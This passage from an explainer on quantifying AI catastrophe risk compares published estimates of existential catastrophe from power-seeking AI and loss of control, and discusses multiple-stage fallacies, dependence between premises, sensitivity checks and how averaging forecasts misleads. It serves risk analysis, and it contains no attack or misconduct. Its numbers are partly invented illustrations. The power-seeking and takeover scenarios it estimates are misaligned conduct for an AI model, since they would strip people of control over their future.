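If a large disaster has a probability of 20 percent, 45 percent of such disasters are permanent, and gradual disempowerment adds 3 percent, the total is 9 + 3 = 12 percent. Using the formula also avoids judging a policy only by the share of disasters that are permanent, which can rise even when the policy makes the world safer. Suppose a policy prevents mostly recoverable disasters, reducing the probability of any large disaster from 20 to 11 percent and of a permanent one from 9 to 8 percent. The permanent share then rises from 45 to 73 percent.

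The published results answer different questions, so they cannot simply be averaged:

| Source | Outcome | Period or condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | About 5%, later over 10% |
| Barrett and Baum | Global catastrophe from self-improving AI | None given | No probability |
| MTAIR project | Several kinds of failure | Chosen by the user | Depends on the user's inputs |
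| Cappelen and colleagues | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of human autonomy | A few thousand years | 0.01 to 66%, probably at least 5% |
| Contest entry | Unrecoverable catastrophe by any AI route | If human-level AI arrives by 2070 | 11.7% |

Even the two closest figures, Carlsmith's 5.1 percent and the contest entry's 5.7 percent for loss of control, need adjusting before they can be compared. Carlsmith's figure includes the chance that the necessary AI never arrives. Dividing it by 0.65, the probability that the AI does arrive, gives about 8 percent, which is somewhat higher than the contest entry's figure.

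### Whether products and lists bias the answer

Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. His example is Nate Silver's forecast about Donald Trump's first presidential campaign, which listed six stages Trump would have to get through. Six stages at 50 percent each give a combined probability of less than 2 percent.

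The main mistake, according to a passage that Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes, is failing to imagine that all the earlier stages have already happened. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises show how much this could matter. Suppose half of all worlds are careless and half are careful. In careless worlds the two premises have probabilities of 90 and 60 percent, and in careful ones 40 and 20. The averages match Carlsmith's figures of 65 and 40 percent, and their product is 26 percent. But the true chance of both is (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) / 2 = 31 percent, because a world where the fourth premise came true is probably a careless one. The fifth premise's probability given the fourth would then be 48 percent, and the final estimate would be 6.1 percent instead of 5.1.

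Forecasters also hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 80 percent cannot get more than 11 percent after multiplying ten steps. Multiplying the steps also leaves out every path to catastrophe on which one of the premises is false. Carlsmith accepts this last point, calls his estimate a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for other power-seeking scenarios.

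Multiplication can still be valid, because some outcomes do require many things to happen. Carlsmith replies that stating an argument in fewer steps can hide how many things must happen. As a check, he reformulated the argument with three premises of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gives about 5 percent. The check is weak, because he deliberately made the two sets of figures consistent. A better test would be to have different people estimate the probabilities for the long and short versions, then compare the results.

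*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that lists of alternatives have the opposite problem. Ten independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, at 5 percent each, give about a 40 percent chance of at least one, so guesses that are each slightly too high soon add up to a large risk.

A list of survival stories that is too short can overstate the risk. Forecasters unwilling to give any of the four stories more than a 50 percent chance will never get a risk below 6.25 percent, however safe the world is. Cappelen and colleagues allow for an extra category of "other survival stories". If it had a 30 percent chance of saving humanity after the other four had failed, the risk would fall from 6.25 to 4.4 percent, just below their suggested minimum but still far above the optimist's 0.01 percent. But a forecaster who kept adding stories could make the risk look as small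 as they liked.

Ignoring dependence biases the same method in the opposite direction, making the risk look too low. If each of the four stories has a 70 percent chance in a well-run world and a 30 percent chance in a badly run one, and the two worlds are equally likely, each story's average chance is 50 percent. Treating the stories as independent gives a 6.25 percent risk that all four fail, but the correct figure is (0.3⁴ + 0.7⁴) / 2, or 12.4 percent. Because the biases can work in either direction, it is safer to estimate the same outcome in both ways and investigate any large gap.

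### Guessed inputs and a sensitivity check

Every input to these calculations is partly a guess. Jackson and colleagues note that flood modelers can check their results against flood records, but the catastrophes in AI risk models have never happened. Adding detail to a model does not solve this, and participants in their workshop worried that complicated models look more accurate than they are. Models that cover only some scenarios may also understate the total risk.

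A sensitivity check shows which guesses affect the total most. The following table starts from the worked example in which the factors tend to coincide, where the total was 20.5 percent, and changes one input at a time. The ranges, like the original numbers, are invented.

| Input | Range | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with both factors | 20 to 60% | 12.5 to 28.5% |
| Probability of intense competition | 30 to 70% | 15.1 to 25.9% |
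| Dependence between the factors | None to always coinciding | 17.5 to 22.5% |
| Risk with neither factor | 1 to 10% | 18.9 to 22.5% |
| Risk with fast takeoff alone | 8 to 25% | 19.8 to 21.5% |
| Risk with intense competition alone | 5 to 20% | 20.0 to 21.5% |

(In the second row, a fast takeoff still has a probability of 80 percent under intense competition and 20 percent under mild competition.)

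Someone with a limited research budget should therefore study the world with both factors first. But changing one input at a time can understate the uncertainty. The total is 6.8 percent if the probability of intense competition and all four risks take their lowest values, and 40.3 percent if all five take their highest. Carlsmith got a similarly wide range, from about 1 to 40 percent, using low and high guesses for the six premises. Carlsmith's central estimate also moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending on mood and on which considerations came to mind.

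Some conclusions are less sensitive to this than the total is. Slowing takeoff lowers the risk in every row of the table, but it is much less certain whether it lowers the risk more than reducing competition does. Suppose competition drives speed, so that making competition mild also makes a fast takeoff less likely. The risk then falls to 7 percent, compared with 7.5 percent if takeoff is slow and competition stays as it was. This comparison assumes that intense competition alone carries a risk of 10 percent. Slowing takeoff would be the better policy if that figure were 5 percent, since the total risk would fall to 5 percent, but clearly the worse one if it were 20 percent, since the total would then be 12.5 percent.

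For this reason Jackson and colleagues recommend several models with different structures. Two models may give different estimates of the risk but show that the same measure reduces it most, which is enough for many decisions. Deciding whether a system is safe to release, however, depends on the size of the risk itself. Agreement between models also counts for less if they share an assumption, such as that AI systems with the same flaw fail independently. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) lists the lack of better methods for correlated failures among the most important gaps in the field.

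### What averages hide

People who combine forecasts usually report an average, and the result depends heavily on what they average. *AI Survival Stories* includes an optimist and a pessimist. Averaging their probabilities for each story gives 50 percent each time, and therefore a risk of 6.25 percent, but this represents a moderate person unlike either of them. If we instead assume that one of them is right and nobody knows which, we average their final risk estimates and get 33 percent.

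The combined probability also depends on the type of average used. In the 2023 debate between concerned and sceptical forecasters, the groups ended at 20 and 0.12 percent. The ordinary mean of those figures is about 10 percent, and the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.5 percent. Neither is close to what either group believes. Even people who work through the same premises can disagree widely. According to the contest entry, reviewers of Carlsmith's argument gave estimates that differed by about six orders of magnitude.

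An average of conflicting estimates can still be the right number for a single decision, such as how much to spend on safety research when the budget cannot depend on who turns out to be right. But it doesn't show what would settle the dispute. *Why They Disagree* (2025) separates disagreements about forecasts, causes, definitions and values. New evidence can settle disagreements about forecasts, and research can narrow those about causes, but people who mean different things by catastrophe, or value the future differently, have to clarify or negotiate their differences.

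Publishing the whole table of worlds shows these differences. Suppose two people both put the total risk at 20.5 percent. One gets this total from the table in the worked example. The other gives each of the four worlds a risk of 20.5 percent, because they think superintelligence is equally dangerous however it arrives. Only the first person has a reason to slow takeoff or ease competition.
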